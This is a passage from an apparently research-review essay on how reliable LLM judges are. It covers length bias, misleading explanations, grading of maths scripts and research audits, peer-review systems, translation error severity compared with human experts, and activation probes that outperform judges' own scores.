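Longer texts contain more material that can raise a judge's score. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human experts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field for a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered software syntax and general background, with a few sentences on the orientation problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, compared with a human score of 5.87.

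Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge mistook broad coverage for a real answer. This is plausible, but they don't show the critique, so it is unclear whether the judge noticed that the response barely addressed the question. A second case is easier to classify. The user asked about Streamable HTTP, a technical protocol, and received a 14,000-token response mainly about a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two, so it missed the flaw and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

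The effect of length varied across the benchmark. As texts got longer, four strong judges generally became less accurate on one set of research reports, on scientific surveys and on long solutions with a final answer to check, but some became more accurate on creative writing. Long texts are also harder to check, so lower accuracy on them doesn't necessarily mean that the judges prefer them.

Some studies found no preference for longer texts, or a preference for shorter ones. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports no significant preference for long passages over normal ones when all the passages contained true answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that many models favoured the shorter response on ContextualJudgeBench, and that further training improved results in most categories. For the open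 models in that comparison, the researchers took the response the model assigned the higher probability, instead of having the model write a verdict. This method can itself favour short texts, because each extra word lowers the total probability unless the calculation corrects for length.

Studies of length bias usually show that a judge prefers longer answers. To show underweighting, a study would also have to show that the judge named a flaw in the longer answer. Of the experiments on length and detail described here, only the one by Wu and Aji reports critiques that name such flaws.

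### Explanations attached to an answer

Judges can also give a wrong answer more credit because of the explanation that comes with it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges labelled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers varied the explanations for 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones while keeping the answers the same. Ordinary explanations were either a short justification written after the answer or the step-by-step reasoning the model produced with it.

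A judge called some wrong answers definitely incorrect when they came with no explanation. It accepted 36–39% of these when they came with a plausible explanation, and 10% when the explanation contained only generic text. The labels came from separate runs, so the judge could not see its other verdicts on the same answer. Some verdicts would change between runs anyway, so the 10% is a useful baseline.

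Explanations made most of the judges more lenient in general:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability, called discrimination, is z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected), where z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve. The decision threshold is half the sum of the same two terms, and a lower threshold means that the judge accepts answers more readily. For the averages above, a short justification lowers the threshold from about −0.46 to −0.84 but barely changes discrimination, which goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because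 accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The explanation had to support the answer. When the researchers attached reasoning from a different question, all 14 judges became more inclined to reject. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not follow the main pattern and rejected *more* wrong answers when they saw an ordinary explanation.

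Only labels were available to analyse, so it is impossible to tell whether the judges missed the conflict with the image or noticed it but let the argument outweigh it.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied the same question with text. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger judge, accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, dropping from 55.8% to 35.4%. The table shows the effect on wrong and correct answers, calculated from the published figures.

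| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Other weak judges also became more lenient, so the result for Qwen3-8B was not just a preference for its own work. Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. In one example, the model was asked who the girl in a Green Day music video was. It placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman.

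DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently used the reasoning to find mistakes, but they also became more likely to reject correct answers, and Claude rejected nearly half of them. Good writing also influenced strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. This made it less fluent but no less accurate, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Replacing those facts with false ones increased the effect. Fluency and factual accuracy therefore both mattered, but the judges answered only yes or no, so the experiment does not show which errors they detected.

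### When detail deserves credit

A judge is often right to prefer a detailed answer, because it may contain a warning or condition that the user needs. Omitting it can itself be a serious flaw. A judge that gave no weight to completeness would reward answers that avoid mistakes by saying almost nothing.

Human raters reward detail too. In Wu and Aji's experiment, every group of judges favoured longer answers, the experts least and GPT-4 most. The crowd workers even rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, a mistake that GPT-4 did not make on average. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that human evaluators often mixed up criteria such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers.

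Judges may therefore be reproducing human preferences rather than showing a bias of their own. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking, which comes from an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena's, which comes from people's votes. But the judge's ranking had correlations of only 0.40 and 0.51 with two benchmarks that do not depend on preferences, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the human ranking. With only eight models these figures are rough, but they suggest that the judge's ranking matched measured ability less closely than the human ranking did.

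How much detail is worth also depends on the task. Cao and colleagues found that preferred responses tended to be wordier in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, and less wordy in a second dataset, whose labels came from benchmark tests. The experts in Wu and Aji's study offer a more specific standard for short factual answers. They rated long answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones (1024 and 1029 points), but rated long answers with major errors 137 points lower.

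## Judges at work: grading proofs, reviewing papers and auditing research

In practice, LLM judges mark exam scripts, review submitted papers and audit research. These texts contain flaws that nobody planted, often many at once. An expert's score shows how much those flaws should lower the judge's score. But researchers usually don't know which flaws the judge noticed, so they need its critique to explain a score far above the expert's.

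### A lenient judge that overlooked the faults

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on an exam for candidates to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates have two hours to write a judgment on an unseen case. The official committee marked the models' judgments out of 100. The researchers then gave the same three judgments to GPT-4o, along with the correct legal analysis and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

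| Written by | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions (of 30): GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark is 50, but a fundamental error disqualifies the candidate whatever the total. The committee found such errors in all three texts. Claude cited articles of law that do not exist, GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that was not in the case, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

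By Karp and colleagues' account, GPT-4o mainly failed to detect the flaws, although the scores alone could suggest extreme underweighting. GPT-4o had instructions to list the deficiencies behind each score, but they report that its feedback was superficial and largely missed the weaknesses the committee had found. They did not count the flaws in each critique, so GPT-4o may still have named a few without lowering its scores for them.

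The comparison covered only three texts, and the committee knew AI had written them, which may have made it stricter. Strict marking would not explain why GPT-4o scored the best and worst judgments only 5 points apart while the committee scored them 29 points apart.

### Marking student mathematics

*RealMath-Eval* covers far more student answers and prints some of the critiques. Its 224 answers come from high-school assessments, with 16 answers to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences and derivatives. Experts marked them against rubrics that award points cumulatively, so a student who has everything right up to a step labelled "3 points" earns 3 in total.

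Four models released in late 2025 and early 2026 marked the same answers with the same rubrics. They also marked 224 solutions written by smaller language models simulating students, which the experts had scored in the same way. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between judge and expert scores, which gives large gaps more weight) and the share of scores that were off by at least 2 points.

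| Judge | Squared error: students | Squared error: models | Off by 2 or more: students | Off by 2 or more: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

No judge matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the student answers. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human scores matched exactly on 82% of them and never differed by 2 points or more, so unclear rubrics can't account for judge errors of this size.

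The gap between student and model-written work suggests that the judges sometimes had trouble following what a student had done. Students' mistakes were more varied than models' mistakes, and a small language model used as a test assigned much lower probabilities to the steps in them. Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main cause, because when the researchers rewrote 72 misgraded answers in a textbook style without changing the mathematics, 64 of the new scores were still off by at least 2 points.

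None of these figures separates missed errors from underweighted ones, and they include scores that were too low as well as too high. The researchers sorted the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by 2 or more. They attributed 26 to disagreement about how heavily to penalise an error, 20 to logical rigour and 18 to skipped steps or non-standard working. Even these categories mix the two kinds of failure. The rigour category is defined as gaps that the judge overlooked, but in one of its published examples the judge named the gap.

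That example is one of four for which the researchers print part of Gemini's critique. All scores are out of 14.

| Problem | Expert | Gemini 3 Pro | How the critique treats the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2 | 11 | Calls it a "Major Error" |
| Sequence, with only a fragment of a derivation | 1 | 7 | Praises the fragment as a valid alternative method |
| Triangle | 9 | 14 | Notes missing algebra, but assumes the student did it |
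| Sequence, with an incomplete proof | 5 | 10 | Names the gap and takes off one point |

In the last of these, the sequence starts with an unknown number t, and each later term is 1 plus three times the sum of all the terms before it. The student had to find the t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning each term is the same multiple of the one before, and then add up a related sequence.

The student wrote out the first three terms (t, 3t + 1 and 12t + 4), required a constant ratio between them, and correctly found t = 1. But checking three terms does not establish the ratio for the fourth. The student left out a short argument that covers the later terms. If aₙ is the nth term, subtracting the rule for aₙ from the rule for aₙ₊₁ gives aₙ₊₁ = 4aₙ from the second term onwards. In the second part, the student left out the first term of a sum and miscounted the rest. The student's formula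 gives 3 for the sum of the first two terms, but the correct total is 8.

The rubric required both a general proof and a correct sum, and the expert gave 5 points. Gemini's critique noted that the student "failed to verify the geometric sequence for all n" and accurately described the mistakes in the sum. Gemini still gave 6 out of 7 for the first part and 4 out of 7 for the second. It added these marks correctly to get 10, but it underestimated the severity of the missing proof, for which it deducted only one point.

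The trigonometric case is different because Gemini's critique correctly called the error major. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini still took off only 3 points. It gave "error carried forward" credit, under which later work can earn marks if it follows properly from an earlier mistake. The rubric did not allow this credit, and the expert gave 2 points for the first part and nothing for the second.

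Many teachers carry errors forward, and the prompt may have encouraged Gemini to do the same. It explained the cumulative points but also told the judge to award partial credit and reward correct reasoning. Another prompt made the judge verify every step before scoring, and the share of Gemini's scores that were off by 2 or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. This could mean that finding errors was not the bottleneck, but that prompt also asked whether the steps after the first error were consistent with it, which again encourages carrying the error forward. Showing the judge two marked answers to the same problem barely helped, with 26.0% of scores still off by 2 or more.

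The researchers conclude from the trigonometric case and the incomplete proof that the judge failed more at awarding points than at finding the error. The critiques of those two scripts support this, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. All four published scores are at least 5 points too high, and only about 2% of Gemini's scores, or roughly five scripts, were that far off in either direction. The case studies are therefore among Gemini's largest errors, and its smaller ones may have other causes.

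### Auditing research packages

*The Last Human-Written Paper* provides a count instead of selected examples. It proposes that researchers publish their claims, code, results and a record of failed approaches in a structured package for AI agents to read. An LLM judge audits each package without running the code. It labels each finding critical, major, minor or a suggestion, scores the package from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and gives an overall grade.

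The researchers tested the auditor by planting five faults in each of 23 packages built from real machine-learning papers. The design resembles the planted-error experiments described earlier, but here the judge had to examine a whole research project and grade it as well as find the faults.

| Planted fault | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 |
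| A claim that recommends an approach the package records as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would refute it | 21 |
| An experiment attached to a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The second fault shows most clearly where the judge's grading went wrong. The auditor labelled it critical, the most severe rating available, in 22 of the 23 packages. The fault belongs to one of the six dimensions, which covers the record of what the researchers tried. The rubric prescribes a score of 1 on this dimension when the record contradicts the claims and 2 when it is boilerplate, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases. Gemini had mistaken the serious flaw in the incomplete proof for a small one, whereas the auditor recognised that the fault was serious and still gave a middling or good score.

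The size of the failure is somewhat uncertain. The auditor may have interpreted the description of a 1 as a package full of contradictions, not one with a single bad claim. The researchers also do not compare these scores with scores for the same packages before they planted the faults. A package that scored 3 might have scored 5 without the fault, in which case the fault did lower the score, though not as far as the rubric required.

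In 17 of the 23 packages, the auditor rounded its overall grade, the mean of six numbers, up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. A mean has only one correct value, so this error, unlike a judgment about how much a contradiction matters, is not open to argument. The auditor made the error in stating the verdict, and it favoured packages that each contained two planted faults of the kind the researchers rated critical.

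The researchers propose that language models should list their findings and a fixed rule should compute the dimension scores from that list, so that a critical contradiction would lower the score automatically. Such a rule could not penalise faults that the model fails to list. In the audit, the auditor missed 18 of the 23 experiments attached to non-existent claims, apparently because it worked through the package claim by claim. The researchers suggest catching these with an ordinary program that checks every cross-reference.

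### Peer review

*BadScientist* (2025) found that model reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Underweighting such concerns matters in peer review because the verdict decides what enters the scientific record.

Missing flaws is not always the main weakness of model reviewers. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviews of 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. It pooled every flaw that any reviewer raised, used a language model to check each one against the paper, and measured the share of valid flaws each review caught. Reviewer2, one of the five systems, caught 64% of the critical flaws on average, compared with 31% for human reviews. The other four systems caught between 20% and 35%. The labels are rough, since experts agreed only modestly with the model about which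 flaws were critical.

Phan and colleagues then compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews caught a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers, by about 5 percentage points, and their claims about novelty had better support in the literature when the paper was accepted. The only significant difference among the five automated systems was that DeepReview was slightly better at putting critical flaws before minor ones when the paper was accepted. Phan and colleagues conclude that the systems apply much the same standard regardless of a paper's merit.

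This would fit a reviewer whose concerns have little connection to its verdict, but it is weak evidence for one:

- The human reviews helped to determine which papers the conferences accepted, so some link between the two was bound to appear.
- The share of flaws caught does not measure how damning a review is. A reviewer that names half the flaws scores 50% on a paper with two flaws and 50% on a paper with ten, although the second review is far more critical.
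- The automated systems' results varied more from paper to paper than the human ones, so a difference of 5 points would have been harder to detect.
- The comparison covers the text of the critiques and leaves out the scores that the systems gave. It therefore cannot show whether a system counted the flaws it named.

Language models' scores can separate weak papers from strong ones. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested a reviewing product called AIPR on 300 submissions to the ICLR conference, half of which the conference had rejected. When each accepted paper was paired with each rejected one, AIPR, using GPT-5.4-mini, gave the accepted paper the higher score in about 82% of pairs, counting ties as half. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of those in the highest-scoring fifth. Georgantas has a contact address at the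 product's own domain, so the test is not disinterested, but he registered his hypotheses before comparing any scores with outcomes.

AIPR's model scores five qualities of a paper, and a fixed formula combines them into an overall score. Georgantas also gave the larger GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt that asked only for a score from 0 to 100. On a subset of 100 papers, those scores ordered 80% of pairs correctly. The full product, running on the same model, ordered 87% correctly, but the difference could be due to chance. A fixed formula also doesn't guarantee that serious flaws count for much. Rigour carries 2 of the 11.5 parts in AIPR's formula, so taking 50 points off a paper's rigour score lowers the total by less than 9 points.

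These results are consistent with the finding in *BadScientist*, because a judge can rank papers correctly without scoring each one correctly. A judge that scored every paper 10 points too high would keep them in the same order, but would still recommend accepting some whose serious flaws it had named.

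## How judges rate the severity of errors, compared with human experts

In machine translation research, an annotator marks each error in a translation and labels its severity, and a formula with fixed penalties then calculates the score. A wrong score must therefore come from a missed error, a falsely reported error or a wrong severity label.

### Scores computed from marked errors

The usual scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators highlight each error, choose a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label the error major, minor or neutral. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar and carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error is a small imperfection with a penalty of 1 point, and a neutral error is a matter of taste with no penalty.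 The penalty for a minor punctuation error is only 0.1 points, but dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning, so it carries the full 5 points.

Freitag and colleagues left out a fourth level, critical, because they expected annotators to disagree about where it begins. Other versions include it. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, score the errors that LLM judges list with this formula:

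score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor)

Scores range from 0, for a perfect translation, down to −25. A major error subtracts 5 points and a minor error subtracts 1, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. If the judge finds all three errors but labels the major one minor, the score is −3. If it misses the major error, the score is −2. Underrating a major error therefore distorts the score almost as much as missing it.

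Freitag and colleagues chose the penalty of 5 for major errors by testing weights from 1 to 10, not by asking readers how much such errors bother them. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) later obtained a similar figure from people's own scores. In their protocol, *Error Span Annotation*, annotators mark errors as major or minor and then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. For English-to-German translations, the researchers found that counting a major error about 4.8 times as much as a minor one best reproduced the overall scores.

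The annotators may have learned part of that ratio from their training. The tutorial had them give 80 to a translation with one minor error and 20 to a translation with one major error, so the major error lost four times as many points.

People's overall scores were also a little better than scores computed by formula from the errors they marked. They agreed more closely with an independent set of expert MQM scores, although the difference was small in one of the two groups of annotators. One reason is that a formula can deduct points twice for one mistake. In translating "I've entered the burrata dimension", a system used the German verb for entering data, which also takes a different auxiliary. The annotator therefore marked two places for one mistake, but still gave the translation 70 out of 100.

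### Major errors that judges find and underrate

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison of how LLM judges and experts rate severity. Three professional linguists annotated each of 600 translations from English to Russian. The LLM judges received short instructions and two worked examples, and listed the errors in one translation at a time.

Experts and judges rated every error from 1 to 5. The scale comes from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), where a 1 is a negligible or arguable error that some translators would not call a mistake. Popov and colleagues counted errors that an expert rated 4 or 5 as major, and measured two things:

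- **Found** is the share of major errors where the judge marked an error on the same words, at any severity.
- **Found and rated serious** is the share where the judge also gave its error a 3 or higher.

A judge underrates a major error when it notices the error but rates it 1 or 2. Of all major errors, GPT-5.4 noticed 74.7% and rated 61.3% above 2, so it underrated 18% of the major errors it noticed ((74.7 − 61.3) / 74.7).

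| Judge | Major errors found | Found and rated serious | Underrated, of those found | Errors marked per passage | Marked as major per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 18% | 5.57 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 53.1% | 27% | 5.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 21% | 5.09 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 16% | 4.39 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 12% | 11.96 | 6.12 |
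| Human expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 17% | 5.28 | 1.01 |

The last two columns leave out errors rated 1. The figures for the human expert come from comparing one linguist with each of the other two and averaging the results.

Missed errors were a larger problem than underrated ones. Out of 100 major errors, GPT-5.4 missed about 25 and underrated about 13. GPT-4.1 found nearly as many major errors as GPT-5.4, but it underrated 27% of those it found, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4. Detecting errors and rating their severity are at least partly separate abilities, so a developer who improves a judge's detection cannot assume that its severity ratings will improve too.

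The true loss of penalty points is probably larger than these figures suggest. Popov and colleagues allowed a margin of one level, so they counted a major error as "rated serious" even if the judge rated it 3. But when they converted the ratings to MQM, they treated both 2 and 3 as minor. A major error rated 3 therefore loses four-fifths of its penalty but is not counted as "underrated".

The test counted a judge as finding an error if the text it marked shared even one character with the text the expert marked. A judge may have marked the right words for the wrong reason, such as by calling a mistranslated phrase clumsy. Some errors that judges appear to have underrated may therefore be errors they missed.

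A judge can find more errors and still be worse at picking the better of two translations. Popov and colleagues computed MQM scores from each judge's marks and checked how often those scores correctly identified the better translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were right 74.7% of the time and GPT-5.4's 67.0%, although GPT-5.4 had found more of the major errors. The human expert's scores were right 75.3% of the time.

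### Judges that make too much of small flaws

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a low underrating rate in the table because it overused the "major" label. It gave that label to about half of the errors it marked, so it seldom underrated a real major error. It marked six times as many major errors as the human expert did, and only 15% of its major errors matched one in the experts' annotations, compared with 65% for the human expert. With penalties of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and no lower limit on the score, its marks would take about 36 points off an average passage, while the expert's would take off about 9.

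Overrating can therefore distort scores as badly as underrating, and a test made up only of serious errors would not reveal overrating. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures with 400 pairs of radiology reports, each containing a reference report and an altered version. The alteration could affect diagnosis or treatment in half of the pairs and was harmless in the other half. The judge listed the differences and labelled each one critical, significant or insignificant. A pair was classified as significant if at least one difference was labelled critical or significant.

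In the researchers' examples, changing "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" is significant, but changing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" to "right hepatic lobe lesion" is harmless. Both changes make the location less precise, and a judge needs medical knowledge to tell which one matters.

The table shows the share of pairs that each of three judges classified correctly. With one prompt, the judge found and rated the differences together. With two prompts, it listed the differences first, then rated each in a separate query.

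| Judge | One prompt: significant | One prompt: harmless | Two prompts: significant | Two prompts: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |

With one prompt, GPT-5.1 recognised almost every significant pair but fewer than half of the harmless ones. The small model Qwen3-8B recognised only 8% of the harmless pairs.

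Rating severity separately did not reliably help. It made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of harmless changes, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant of them and led Gemini 3 Pro to start dismissing significant errors. This suggests that doing two tasks at once was not the only cause of the judges' mistakes.

The results for harmless pairs may somewhat understate how well judges perform, because under the published rule a judge gets credit for such a pair only if it lists at least one difference and labels it insignificant. A judge that sensibly ignored the rewording and listed nothing would get no credit.

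*MQM-APE* gives further evidence that judges list trivial errors. The model that judged a translation also corrected each error it had listed, then compared the corrected version with the original. If the correction did not improve the translation, the researchers removed the error from the score. Agreement with human experts' rankings of translation systems then rose by up to 5.8 percentage points for seven of the eight models tested and did not change for the eighth. Some of the removed errors may have been false complaints rather than real but trivial errors.

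### Errors that people and judges rank differently

A judge can be too strict about one kind of error and too lenient about another. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, using short Chinese descriptions of photographs. Each description contained one error in a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. For example, a man in a yellow shirt became a man in a purple shirt. Twenty-five university students and several models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100.

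These are the average scores when the judge could see the photograph, calculated from the published statistical model. A lower score means the judge treated the error as more serious.

| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People scored colour errors 20 points lower than age errors, but GPT-4o scored the two about the same. GPT-4o and people differed more in a text-only version, where the judge saw a correct description instead of the photograph. GPT-4o gave colour errors 79 in that version, and people gave them 38. Part of that difference reflects general leniency, because GPT-4o scored every kind of error much higher without the photograph. Two DeepSeek models, which saw only text, also did not treat colour errors as more serious than age errors.

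Doubao, a model from ByteDance, came closest to the human order. But its scores for different errors were closer together, and many of the differences could have been due to chance.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the human brain processes colour in a special way that the models have not learned, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Its main results also come from only eight photographs. People don't always rank the errors in the same order. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, they rated colour errors as worse than gender errors. How much a wrong shirt colour should matter depends on what the description is for. It could be trivial in a photo album but serious in a description of a missing person.

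The models also gave reasons for their scores, but Sun and colleagues analysed only the scores, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o noticed each wrong colour and treated it as unimportant, or sometimes missed it. It is less likely to have missed the errors in the text-only version, where it was given the correct colour.

### Experts disagree about severity too

The human expert in Popov and colleagues' study underrated 17% of the major errors they found, about the same share as GPT-5.4. Experts can underrate errors by this measure without being too lenient. Suppose one linguist rates an error 4 and another rates it 2. If the first linguist's ratings are the standard, the second has underrated a major error. If the second linguist's ratings are the standard, the error is not major and isn't counted. When a test includes only errors that one person rated highly, someone else's ratings of those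 errors will tend to be lower, even if both people are equally strict on average.

The same effect must account for some of the underrating by LLM judges. Comparing how many errors each judge marks as major helps to separate this effect from real leniency. Claude Opus 4.6 marked nearly as many errors as the human expert but called fewer of them major (0.77 per passage against 1.01), so it seems somewhat lenient. GPT-5.4 marked more major errors than the expert, 1.55 per passage. It disagreed with the experts about *which* errors were major, rather than being lenient in general.

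The same person may not give an error the same severity twice. Kocmi and colleagues asked professional MQM annotators to mark the same translations again two months later. Only 29.3% of the errors overlapped with an error from the other round, and 16.9% overlapped and had the same severity. So when the annotators marked an error both times, they gave it the same severity about 58% of the time. About two-thirds of all their labels were minor, so random labels in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. This suggests that the severity labels were very unstable, though the comparison is rough because the errors marked twice may have had a different mix of severities.

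Experts also differ in how strict they are overall. Among the six professionals who rated Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient took off 3.50 points per passage on average and the strictest took off 6.27. They worked on different selections of documents, which may explain part of the difference.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared LLM judges with people across many languages in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two human annotators scored only 0.45 for marking the same passages as major errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly as high against the humans, at 0.43. For minor errors, the humans scored 0.33 with each other, while Gemini scored about half that with them, at 0.17.

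About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The guidelines told annotators to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety, and the human annotators did so consistently, with almost perfect agreement. The judges had the same instruction but still gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the high scores to the judges' difficulty in telling the two varieties apart, which would make this a failure of detection. The scores alone cannot rule out that the judges recognised the wrong variety but did not apply the penalty.

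## What internal activations and written reasons show

Scores and critiques show only what a judge wrote. With an open model, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. If the activations contain information about a flaw that the verdict doesn't reflect, the judge may have lost that information before producing its verdict.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. Researchers might record a judge's activations for a thousand summaries that experts have rated, fit the probe to most of them, and check whether it predicts the ratings of the rest. They keep the probe simple, often a weighted sum, so that it relies on information in the activations instead of learning to judge summaries itself.

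Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Probes against the judge's own scores

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used both tools on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The two models scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers recorded the activations just before each score and looked for features that were more common in either the summaries experts had rated well or those they had rated badly. They then fitted probes to these features on 1,280 summaries and tested the probes on the other 320.

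The table shows agreement with the experts. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
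| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better than the model's own score in seven of the eight comparisons, though both differences for relevance could be due to chance. Results were split on consistency, the criterion closest to factual error. Gemma's own score did better than the probe, while Qwen's did much worse.

The gap is largest for fluency, but it may come from a difference in standards between the judges and the experts. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the collection is in lower case. If the judges marked the summaries down for that and the experts ignored it, a probe fitted to the experts' ratings would learn to ignore it too. The probe would then have corrected the judges' standard, not recovered a verdict that the judges reached but did not report.

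A probe fitted to expert ratings also has an advantage that the judge lacks. Haldar and colleagues tried to allow for this by fitting a second model to the judge's own output. This improved the judge's agreement with the experts, but the probe still agreed with them more.

In seven of the eight cases, more features marked low-rated summaries than high-rated ones. For consistency, Gemma had 66 features that marked low-rated summaries and 21 that marked high-rated ones. The exception was Qwen on coherence, with 21 for low-rated summaries and 36 for high-rated ones. This imbalance is weak evidence that judges register flaws more readily than merits. Three of the four criteria include an instruction to deduct for faults. High-rated summaries also far outnumbered low-rated ones on three criteria, which made it easier for features that marked low-rated summaries to pass the selection test. And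 the available descriptions of the Gemma features refer to numbers and code, not to flaws in writing.

### The advantage is largest where length misleads

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open models on much more varied material. Their main test used LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part made up of pairs in which the better-looking answer is worse. Fifty judges compared each pair in both orders, and their averaged verdicts agreed with the human label only 45.6% of the time. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

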